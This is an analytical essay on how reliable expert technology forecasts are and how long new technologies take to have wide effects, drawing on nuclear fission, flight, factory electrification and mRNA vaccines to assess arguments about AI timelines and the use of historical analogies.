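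The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more cautious conclusion from the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord accepts that a confident denial by eminent scientists is a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but thinks such denials have proved too unreliable to stake lives on. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird agrees with Ord's conclusion but argues that the cases support it less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest.

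### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Ord writes that Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning, after Rutherford's confidence had irritated him into looking for a way to harness atomic energy. Ord adds in a footnote that historians disagree about the exact date and about how much Szilard had worked out.

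Aird thinks the failure of Rutherford's forecast is less surprising because his dismissal helped prompt the discovery that refuted it. A commenter replied that this strengthens the case against relying on such forecasts. The commenter argued that Rutherford could hardly have foreseen this effect, and that experts' denials would be worse than useless if they regularly provoked the breakthroughs they ruled out. Aird partly conceded the point but doubted that forecasts backfire in general.

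The commenter is right that a refutation still shows how unpredictable research is, even if the forecast provoked it. But "the very next morning" measures the time from Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy to the first idea for harnessing it. Physicists needed nine more years to build a working reactor. Rutherford was wrong about whether people could ever harness atomic energy, but he would have been right if he had said only that nobody would do it within five years.

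Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford foresaw a weapon and was hiding the possibility. If so, his remark is not evidence of how well experts forecast in private, although the public would still have been wrong to rely on it.

Enrico Fermi's case is better evidence. In 1939 he told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if "we may die of it". Less than four years later, Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor.

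Aird points out that Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent may have been a good one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. Checking Fermi's calibration would require many of his forecasts, selected without regard to how they turned out.

A single outcome carries some information about a forecaster's calibration. Suppose that when one physicist gives events a 10 per cent chance, a tenth of them happen, but when a more doubtful physicist gives events the same chance, half of them happen. A success like Fermi's is five times as likely if the forecast came from the doubtful physicist. Fermi's success would be modest evidence of excessive doubt if someone had picked the forecast before knowing the result, but people retell this one because the reactor worked.

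A commenter added that an expert who thinks the chance is ten per cent but calls it "remote" misleads the public about as badly as an expert who is wrong, so if AI researchers do the same, their dismissals are no guide to how close AGI is. Aird answered that listeners can ask for a number, as someone did in 1939, and that it helps to know whether experts are estimating badly or communicating badly. The commenter also argued that the exact percentage hardly matters, because less than four years before the reactor ran, one of the best-informed people in the world lacked most of the information needed to tell whether it was possible. This seems the most useful lesson of the case, and it holds even if ten per cent was a reasonable estimate.

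Yudkowsky also remembers reading that Fermi estimated a year later that useful power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky had lost the source, so this adds little evidence.

The evidence for the third case is weaker. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". They flew in 1903. Aird suggests this might not have been a failed forecast, because Wright may have invented the story to make the achievement more impressive, misremembered what he said seven years earlier, or spoken in frustration without meaning to make a prediction. The remark was also private, so it is poor evidence about experts' public forecasts.

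Commenters objected that Aird had no evidence for any of these explanations. One added that the average twentieth-century prediction probably has flaws just as bad, so a critic could excuse almost any failed prediction by saying it wasn't a serious forecast. The warning is fair, but it doesn't make Wright's story more reliable. The brothers kept working after 1901, which fits a passing complaint at least as well as a firm belief that success was fifty years away.

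Ord also refers to a "staggering list" of eminent scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades away. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on a list that Yudkowsky cites. The first seemed genuine, but Aird found the last only on other pages that gave no source. Two checks are too few to show how much of the list is reliable.

### Searching for failures

Even if all these statements were clear mistakes, they would not show how often experts make such mistakes. Ord and Yudkowsky probably did not pick them at random from all expert predictions. Aird guesses that they looked for failures or already knew of some that suited their point. People who search for striking failures are almost equally likely to find four whether experts are right 99 per cent of the time or 1 per cent.

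This can be put as a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if experts are right 1% of the time ÷ chance of the evidence if they are right 99% of the time

Someone's odds on the two hypotheses after seeing the evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change their odds.

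Suppose experts have made 1,000 recorded statements that some technology is impossible or far off, and a searcher can find every one that proved wrong. There will be about ten failures if experts are right 99 per cent of the time and about 990 if they are right 1 per cent of the time. The searcher will almost certainly find at least four in either case, so finding four doesn't show how reliable experts are. If four statements were drawn at random and all proved wrong, that would be strong evidence that experts are often wrong.

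| How someone obtained four failures | Chance if experts are right 99% of the time | Chance if experts are right 1% of the time | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched 1,000 statements | 99% | nearly 100% | 1.01 |
| Searched 100 statements | 1.8% | nearly 100% | about 54 |
| Drew four at random | 0.000001% | 96% | about 96 million |

Four failed forecasts can be worthless or overwhelming evidence, depending on how someone found them. How the cases were chosen matters more than how few there are. One commenter pointed out that someone with no idea what a sweet weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. Aird agreed, but added that this works only if the sweet is typical of the packet.

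The middle row of the table shows that failed forecasts someone searched for can still be informative if there were few cases to search. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point in reply to Aird. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, at least 2 per cent of important technologies took almost the whole world by surprise. That minimum depends on who draws up the list of 100, and it assumes that both technologies did surprise almost everyone.

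Nobody has counted how many denials experts have made, so we don't know which row of the table is closest to the truth. Aird notes that the AI researcher Stuart Russell also uses the Fermi case. This repetition might mean that clear failures are hard to find, although Aird thinks it more likely that the writers influenced one another.

### Why a good record may give no warning

The percentage of denials that prove right also does not quite measure what matters for Yudkowsky's argument. If a technology arrives in 2000, and experts say every year from 1900 to 1999 that it will not arrive within the next five years, they are right from 1900 to 1994 and wrong from 1995 to 1999. That makes 95 of their 100 forecasts correct, but the experts never give any warning, because they say the same thing every year.

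Yudkowsky can therefore accept that experts are usually right when they call a technology distant. His argument depends on whether they become less doubtful as the technology gets closer. If 90 per cent of experts doubt a technology when it is fifty years away and 30 per cent still doubt it when it is five years away, a randomly chosen expert's doubt favours the longer wait by three to one. If 85 per cent still doubt it at five years, that doubt is almost no evidence either way.

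Fermi's case shows that an expert can doubt a breakthrough that is close, but it does not show how common this is. LIGO's specialists, by contrast, became more confident as they approached success. They could calculate how much more progress they needed, which Fermi could not do for uranium in 1939, just after the discovery of fission.

### Breakthroughs that did not come on time

Experts have also predicted breakthroughs that did not arrive on time. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades. By 1975 there was still no working fusion power station. Someone who looked only at cases like this could conclude that technologies always take longer than experts expect.

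Forecasts about technologies other than fusion have also failed. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate these predictions, and the panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. The successes included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated predictions included human hibernation for months or years, mining and excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

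Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were accurate and asks how confident they had been. Their statement that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates is ambiguous. But they also listed "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a chance of 17 to 83 per cent. So they must have given the hundred innovations on their first list a chance above 83 per cent. If this reading is right, they were far too confident that the innovations would arrive, which is the opposite of Rutherford's error.

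About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications proved correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that forecasters in 1967 could extend long-standing trends of improving performance and falling cost in computing and communications.

### What scored forecasts can show

A few researchers have tried to replace such anecdotes with counts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied how accuracy varies with the method used and the number of years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked predictions made at least ten years ahead, on technology and other subjects. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed what writers in the 1990s had expected armies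 to have by about 2020. Their results differ widely:

| Technology forecasts scored by | Number of forecasts | Years ahead | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 in all | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | included above | 11 or more | 14% |
| Mullins | 128 | 10 or more | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | 76% (average score) |

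Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A prediction made in 1970 for 2000 would be right if the event came between 1991 and 2009, but wrong if it came in 1985. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, so early arrival counted as a success. They also gave partial credit and removed caveats from the original forecasts. Different methods gave different results even for the same book, *The Year 2000*. Mullins found 12 of the 32 forecasts he checked right, or 38 per cent, while Albright's panel accepted about 45 per cent of the book's hundred innovations.

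The 30 per cent rule also makes distant forecasts easier to get right. A forecast ten years ahead can be off by three years and still count as correct, while one thirty years ahead can be off by nine. Mullins found similar success rates at all the periods studied, from ten years to more than twenty, but this does not mean that people can date distant events as precisely as near ones.

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed this research in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found it hard to learn much from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, because being right half the time is poor for someone who claimed 90 per cent confidence but fine for someone who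 claimed 50. There is also rarely a simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so a high score may only mean that the predictions were easy.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a later attempt that deliberately chose people who were not famous for being right. Arb Research, a forecasting and research group, scored predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and not obvious, but admits that this is a judgement call.

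The scores are open to dispute. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. A reader complained that Arb had marked this prediction wrong. For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI language model score one of Asimov's articles by a similar method. Its scores matched those of Arb's human scorers on seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

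### Both errors in the same forecasts

Mullins's figures for forecasts based on expert opinion are the most relevant to expert doubt. The forecasts come from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and only 10 of the 61 (16 per cent) came true on time. Mullins calculates that random guesses would have been right 21 per cent of the time, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Muehlhauser is also not convinced by this way of modelling a random guess.

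In 19 of the 58 expert forecasts that Mullins kept for statistical analysis, the predicted event had happened, on average about six years earlier than the experts expected. The other 39 events had not happened when Mullins checked, more than fifty years after the study. The six-year figure is uncertain because the forecasts were often loosely worded. For example, a light rocket weapon for soldiers, predicted for 1984, seemed to describe the bazooka, which armies already had in 1942.

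The choice of cases can easily determine the lesson drawn from failed forecasts. The examples of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright all come from technologies that succeeded, where it is possible to find experts who thought the technology was far away. A search through old promises can also find experts who expected too much. Mullins found that long-term forecasts across all subjects were about as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same for technology. However, such comparisons of dates can include only events that happened, so they leave out the most over-optimistic forecasts, which are those of things that never came.

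Most of these studies also check only whether predictions came true, so they miss technologies that nobody predicted. This gap matters even more for the fire-alarm argument. Kott and Perconti call it a profound limitation of their own work, because a country that fails to foresee a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. They also describe a rare study that included predictions that something would not happen. In 1981, researchers collected nine of these and nine predictions that something would happen, all about mental health care. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 had proved correct. This is encouraging, but 18 predictions about one field are weak evidence about breakthroughs in general.

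### Possibility and frequency

Ord's conclusion requires only that experts can be badly wrong about something important, and Fermi's case shows they can be. Fermi, a leading specialist, thought a chain reaction was unlikely less than four years before he produced one. Expert doubt alone therefore does not show that a technology is far off. When the stakes are high, even a well-judged 10 per cent chance may be reason enough to prepare.

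Yudkowsky's "very often" is a claim about frequency, which neither the famous cases nor the scored forecasts can settle. A fair test would start with a list of important technologies chosen without regard to how surprising they were. Researchers would then look up what specialists wrote twenty, ten, five and two years before each one arrived. They would also need specialists' statements about technologies that still do not exist, to see whether specialists were any less doubtful about the ones that were close to arriving.

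Kokotajlo suggested starting with the jumps collected by AI Impacts, which chose them because they broke a trend, whether or not they had surprised experts. The new superconductors surprised theorists, while the George Washington Bridge followed published plans. Technologies that jump probably surprise experts more often than technologies that improve smoothly, so the rate of surprise in these cases would probably be too high for technologies in general. It might still be useful to someone who already had other reasons to expect a jump in AI.

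## The time from first demonstration to wide effect

People can correctly forecast when a technology will first work and still not know when it will change their lives. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity surged only in the 1920s. Messenger RNA vaccines against Covid reached the public less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Both technologies needed decades of work, but vaccine researchers did most of it before their first success, whereas factory owners did most of it after electric motors first worked.

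### Poor first versions and fast improvement

Korzekwa observes that the first version of a technology usually works badly. The first transatlantic telegraph cable fits this pattern, as does the first steamship to cross the Atlantic, which was slower than a fast sailing ship. On the first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first laser, built in 1960, did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

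Korzekwa suggests that engineers who want to reach a milestone concentrate on the one quality it requires and sacrifice others. For example, designers who want a bomber to cross an ocean can give up its ability to carry bombs in order to increase its range. Theodore Maiman seems to have beaten rival teams to the first laser partly because they were pursuing more practical designs, which were harder to get right.

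Progress then often speeds up. From 1800 to 1945 the greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years, and after the invention of the laser it doubled about every six months for over fifteen years. Intensity grew roughly a billionfold in fifteen years at the new pace, compared with less than threefold at the old one. AI Impacts estimates growth of half a per cent a year before the 1940s, much slower than Korzekwa's ten-year doubling, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it is large on either estimate. A poor first version therefore need not mean a long lag. Surgeons successfully operated on an eye with a laser within 18 months of its invention.

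The atomic bomb was useful immediately, which Korzekwa attributes to the Manhattan Project's need to produce a practical weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material. Without those pressures, the project's engineers would probably have built a cruder test device first. The bomb does fit the pattern of rapid improvement, since by 1960 some weapons released about a thousand times as much energy for their weight.

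Computer chips are an exception to the speeding-up, since they improved at a steady rate through major changes in the underlying technology. Korzekwa's examples come mostly from AI Impacts' search for discontinuities, which is more likely to find advances with a distinct first version, and AI may never have one. Korzekwa expects further evidence to show that the patterns apply to a narrower class of advances.

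If AI follows these patterns, the first system with an important new ability will be bad at it, and later systems will improve quickly. People who try the first version and dismiss it could have little time to change their minds. Korzekwa adds that a multi-billion-dollar government project might produce a first version that is already dangerous, as the Manhattan Project did.

### Where the clock starts

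A lag depends on its starting point as much as on the technology. In 2025, people arguing about whether AGI could arrive by 2032 took these very different figures from the history of AI itself:

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models (2018) | GPT-5 (2025) | 7 |
| Backpropagation, a method of training neural networks, in an early form (1970) | AlexNet, a network that far outperformed its rivals at recognising images (2012) | 42 |
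| The first mathematical model of a neuron (1943) | AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol (2016) | 73 |

Sceptics argued that language models would not lead to AGI, and that a better approach, even if researchers found one soon, was extremely unlikely to produce AGI within seven years of its conception. Their opponents pointed to the progress of language models. In 2018 the best AI systems could not pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. By 2025 they were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded like an absurd prediction in 2018.

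The sceptical side answered that GPT-5 was not AGI, so those seven years showed only that AI can progress a lot in that time. This is correct, but the longer counts have the same defect, since AlexNet and AlphaGo were not AGI either. The 42 years also include long periods when computers were too slow, and image datasets too small, to test how well the method could work. A researcher with a new idea today would start with far better computers and software, although some of that software suits only current methods.

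Another reply is that, for judging how much warning people will have, the lag should be measured from when a technology first attracts attention rather than from its conception. Researchers have worked for years on many alternatives to language models, but few outsiders follow them because the results are unimpressive. If one of these approaches succeeds, most of its development may already be over when outsiders notice it, so the remaining lag could be much shorter than the time since the first paper.

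This is a good argument against assuming that there will be plenty of warning, but it does not show that the remaining lag is short. An approach can impress people long before it is ready. Self-driving cars, for example, took over two decades to become good enough for limited public use. People can also choose in hindsight when an approach "became impressive", which lets them make the lag almost as short as they like. And all these counts stop at a technical achievement, so they leave out the time businesses and governments take to use it.

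### Electric motors in factories

The standard example of slow adoption comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. In the late 1980s, many economists were puzzled that computers had spread so widely with little visible gain in productivity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David pointed out that people could have made the same complaint about dynamos in 1900. He also warned against taking the analogy too literally.

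*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) reports that by 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. The table below combines these figures with Devine's productivity data and a figure for 1919 from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

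| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% (1900) | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28 per cent in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the next ten. Measured by the number of motors, the change was more than half complete in 1919, but most of the productivity gain was still to come.

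The delay came partly from how owners used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath them. At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, engineers gave each small group of machines its own motor, and eventually gave one to every machine. Owners could then use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them.

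*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites two estimates that help explain why the layout mattered so much. Cheaper power could not have saved much, because energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, but a better layout could save a great deal, since moving materials took over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill. Even so, an owner with a working steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it. David and Wright find that electrification sped up only after about 1914, when electricity from large regional power stations became much cheaper, and that an investment boom in the 1920s then paid for new plants designed around electric motors.

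Damron studied factory records from North Carolina, where the share of textile mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not, so many owners were missing an available gain. Water-powered factories were less likely to switch than steam-powered ones, which suggests that owners were reluctant to abandon what they had already paid for. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. A hydroelectric plant also made factories more likely to switch, but only those within 30 kilometres. These results suggest that limited access to money and power lines caused part of the delay that people often attribute to the difficulty of reorganising work.

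Electrification was only one of several causes of the surge. Damron cites estimates that it accounted for between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which also raised output. The lag of about forty years therefore ended when several changes coincided, and nobody can say how long it would have lasted with electrification alone.

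Electrification, usually cited as a precedent for slow change, is also a precedent for a sharp rise in the growth rate after a long wait. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by over 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. This growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

Steam power took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, 61 years after James Watt patented an improved engine, according to an article in the IMF's magazine (2025). At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

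### Vaccines from messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from genes to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for a piece of a virus, and the immune system learns to recognise that piece. Biologists identified mRNA in 1961. In 1990 researchers injected it into mice and found that their muscles made the protein it encoded.

Turning this into a vaccine was difficult because the immune system attacked foreign mRNA, which also broke down before it could enter many cells. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks greatly reduced the immune reaction. Other researchers developed tiny fatty particles to protect RNA on its way into cells, and in 2018 American regulators approved the first drug that used them to deliver a related type of RNA.

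Chinese scientists released the sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. On 2 December Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The authorisation came 59 years after biologists identified mRNA, 30 years after the mouse experiment, 15 years after Karikó and Weissman's result and less than 11 months after the release of the sequence. A year later, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose of a Covid vaccine, although many of those vaccines did not use mRNA.

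Governments shortened the lag by paying for doses in advance, which let companies start large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators examined results as they came in. Recipients had to change very little because an injection takes only a few minutes, and health services already knew how to give one.

Even so, designing the vaccine took days, and production and testing took nearly all the remaining time, so better design software could hardly have brought the authorisation forward. The emergency mattered too, because regulators did not approve an mRNA vaccine for any other disease until 2024.

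How soon AI has wide effects depends on how much of the slow work people have already done. Billions of people have phones and internet connections, so AI companies do not have to wait for anything like the power lines that factories needed. But if businesses must redesign their work before they benefit much, most of the delay may still lie ahead.

### The case for slow effects from AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of electricity to predict that AI will transform society over decades. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and organisations decide to use those products, and society adapts its habits, institutions and laws. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity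 and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

They accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but they predict that the economy would change more gradually because the later stages would still take time. This prediction does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so an impressive new model does not refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw part of their evidence from decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on simple techniques that were decades old. Complex systems are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had based its predictions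 partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

They also argue that developers cannot learn everything in a laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where its developers can expand testing only as fast as safety allows. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each workplace. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, frames the issue as whether AGI can be developed in "an ivory tower".

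This argument is stronger than a simple analogy with electricity, because it describes obstacles that people can look for in AI. But the estimate of how long the delay will last is still based largely on past technologies. Although the obstacles explain why adoption takes time, they do not by themselves show that it will take decades.

### Whether AI could shorten its own lag

AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can release an AI system to hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas every motor had to be manufactured and installed. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who have access to AI still need time to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that instant release has probably made adoption slightly faster. They think adoption feels much faster than it is because people have to decide whether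 to use each new AI product as soon as they hear about it.

A more serious reply is that AI might do part of the adapting itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but a capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a company's records, rearrange office procedures and train the staff. How much difference this makes depends on the share of the adaptation that AI can do. If adaptation would normally take T years, AI can do a share p of it, and AI does that share s times as fast, the new lag is:

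new lag = T × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose adaptation would take 20 years and AI works ten times as fast as people. The lag falls to 11 years if AI can do half the work, and to just under four if it can do 90 per cent. Even infinitely fast AI would cut these lags only to ten years and two years, because the rest of the work would still go at the old speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better technology cannot remove much of the delay. Air traffic control, an example in their guide, still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise are obvious. They think a system able to improve its own design would still face such barriers, but they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve self-improving AI.

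The argument is probably right about industries in which the law requires human approval or new equipment takes years to build. It is weaker for work that people do entirely on computers. New companies could organise such work around AI from the start, much as manufacturers in the 1920s built new plants around electric motors, but the AI companies would not need to put up a building first.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises another objection to the inference from history. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, because a slow start would be expected both if AI resembles electricity and if AI spreads slowly until it can do most of the adapting itself. Slow early adoption therefore does little to show which of these is true.

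### What adoption figures measure

According to a survey in August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). That was less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, while personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison does not account for the high price of a computer or how little most people used AI. In the same survey, AI was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, which corresponded to an estimated labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

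Both ends of that range are exactly a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate multiplies the time people spent using AI by a gain of 25 per cent. Nobody observed the extra output directly. The estimate would be too high if workers spent the time they saved on things of little value, and too low if AI let them do work they could not have done before.

User counts can mislead in other ways. Their guide notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, so its early growth was a poor predictor of its later growth. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI had GPT-5 switch to such reasoning automatically, which removed an obstacle that had looked like users' slowness to change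 their habits.

These figures for AI date from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems could do far more by late 2026, so the figures describe an early stage of adoption. Newer counts of users would still not show whether organisations have changed how they work. Faster productivity growth across many industries at once, as in the 1920s, would be much better evidence of a wide effect. The absence of such growth would be harder to interpret, because American factories already got half their power from electric motors in 1919, when their productivity had barely begun to benefit.

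## When a historical case supports a conclusion about a new one

Forecasters compare AI with electric motors because factories had to reorganise before they gained much from motors, and offices may have to do the same for AI. This is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its usual form, where S is the familiar case (the source) and T is the new one (the target):

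1. S resembles T in some known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T plausibly has Q too, or something like it.

Good and bad arguments share this form. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes like the Earth, and thought they might also support life. Franklin was right, but nobody has yet found life on another planet. Philosophers have tried to work out how to judge such arguments before knowing the result.

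### Resemblances that matter

The number of resemblances between two cases depends on who lists them. An advocate will include more likenesses and a critic more differences, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presentation of an analogy "always partisan". This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that people could judge an analogy by counting resemblances, so that two things that agree in nine out of ten known properties would have a 90 per cent chance of sharing any other.

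An extra resemblance can even weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But ancient Mars is the better candidate for life, because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy. Some of the resemblances between the known case and the new one must be observable without a theory. In the known case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. And the new case must not have been shown to lack something essential to that connection. For example, physicists once compared heat to a fluid, which helped them develop a theory of how heat spreads. By Hesse's standard, the analogy failed once they discovered that an engine can turn heat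 into work, because the total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows.

The first condition is hard to defend, because physicists have made good use of purely mathematical analogies. The causal condition is more helpful. The atomic bomb and AI both involve rivalry between governments, but rivalry did not make the bomb thousands of times as powerful as TNT. It may have affected when the bomb arrived, so it is relevant to forecasting the date of a jump but not its size. But this condition is a little too strict. Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve properties and the attraction to metal points, and relied on how consistently the properties occurred together.

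The philosopher Paul Bartha replaces Hesse's conditions with two broader ones. The first, prior association, requires a clear causal, mathematical or statistical connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) describes this assessment as a conversation between an enthusiastic advocate and a polite but sceptical critic.

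With electric motors, the prior association is that the cost of rearranging factories delayed much of the gain. An advocate of slow effects from AI can argue that offices will need rearranging too. A critic who replies that a company can change its software more cheaply than its buildings challenges part of that explanation. The fact that motors contain copper is irrelevant to the argument because the copper played no part in the delay.

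### Whether the precedent is needed at all

The philosopher John Norton thinks that no general conditions separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each sound analogy depends on a particular fact about the cases. His clearest example is Galileo, who saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the bright area. Mountain tops on Earth light up in the same way at sunrise, so Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains and calculated that the highest rose about four miles.

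Galileo's conclusion was justified because the moving patches on the moon were shadows cast by straight rays of light. He had to establish this about the moon itself, and finding more resemblances to the Earth would not have been a substitute. The Earth was a convenient comparison, but he could equally have used a person turning their head towards a lantern, so that the tip of the nose lights up first.

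On this view, people should test an analogy by investigating the target. Engineers do so with the Reynolds analogy, which compares the way a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls with the way it loses heat to them. If the two processes work alike, then

f ÷ 8 = St

where f measures friction and St measures the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so the equation would be very useful if it were true. Measurements showed that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Nobody had to weigh up how much heat resembles momentum in general.

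Bartha agrees that there is no universal rule but objects that Norton's theory covers too few cases, because the shared fact is often what people are trying to discover. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did. The guess was reasonable even though he did not know all the facts that would have guaranteed that he was right.

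The disagreement matters less once one separates two uses of analogy. An analogy can make an idea worth investigating without giving it a definite probability. Schaumann, for example, needed only enough support to make a test worthwhile. Similarly, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch compared a uranium nucleus to a drop of liquid that a slight tap can break apart, which gave physicists a picture of fission that they could develop mathematically. A forecaster who uses a precedent to argue that AI has, say, a 40 per cent chance of arriving suddenly needs much more support, and for this purpose Norton's demand for facts about the target seems right.

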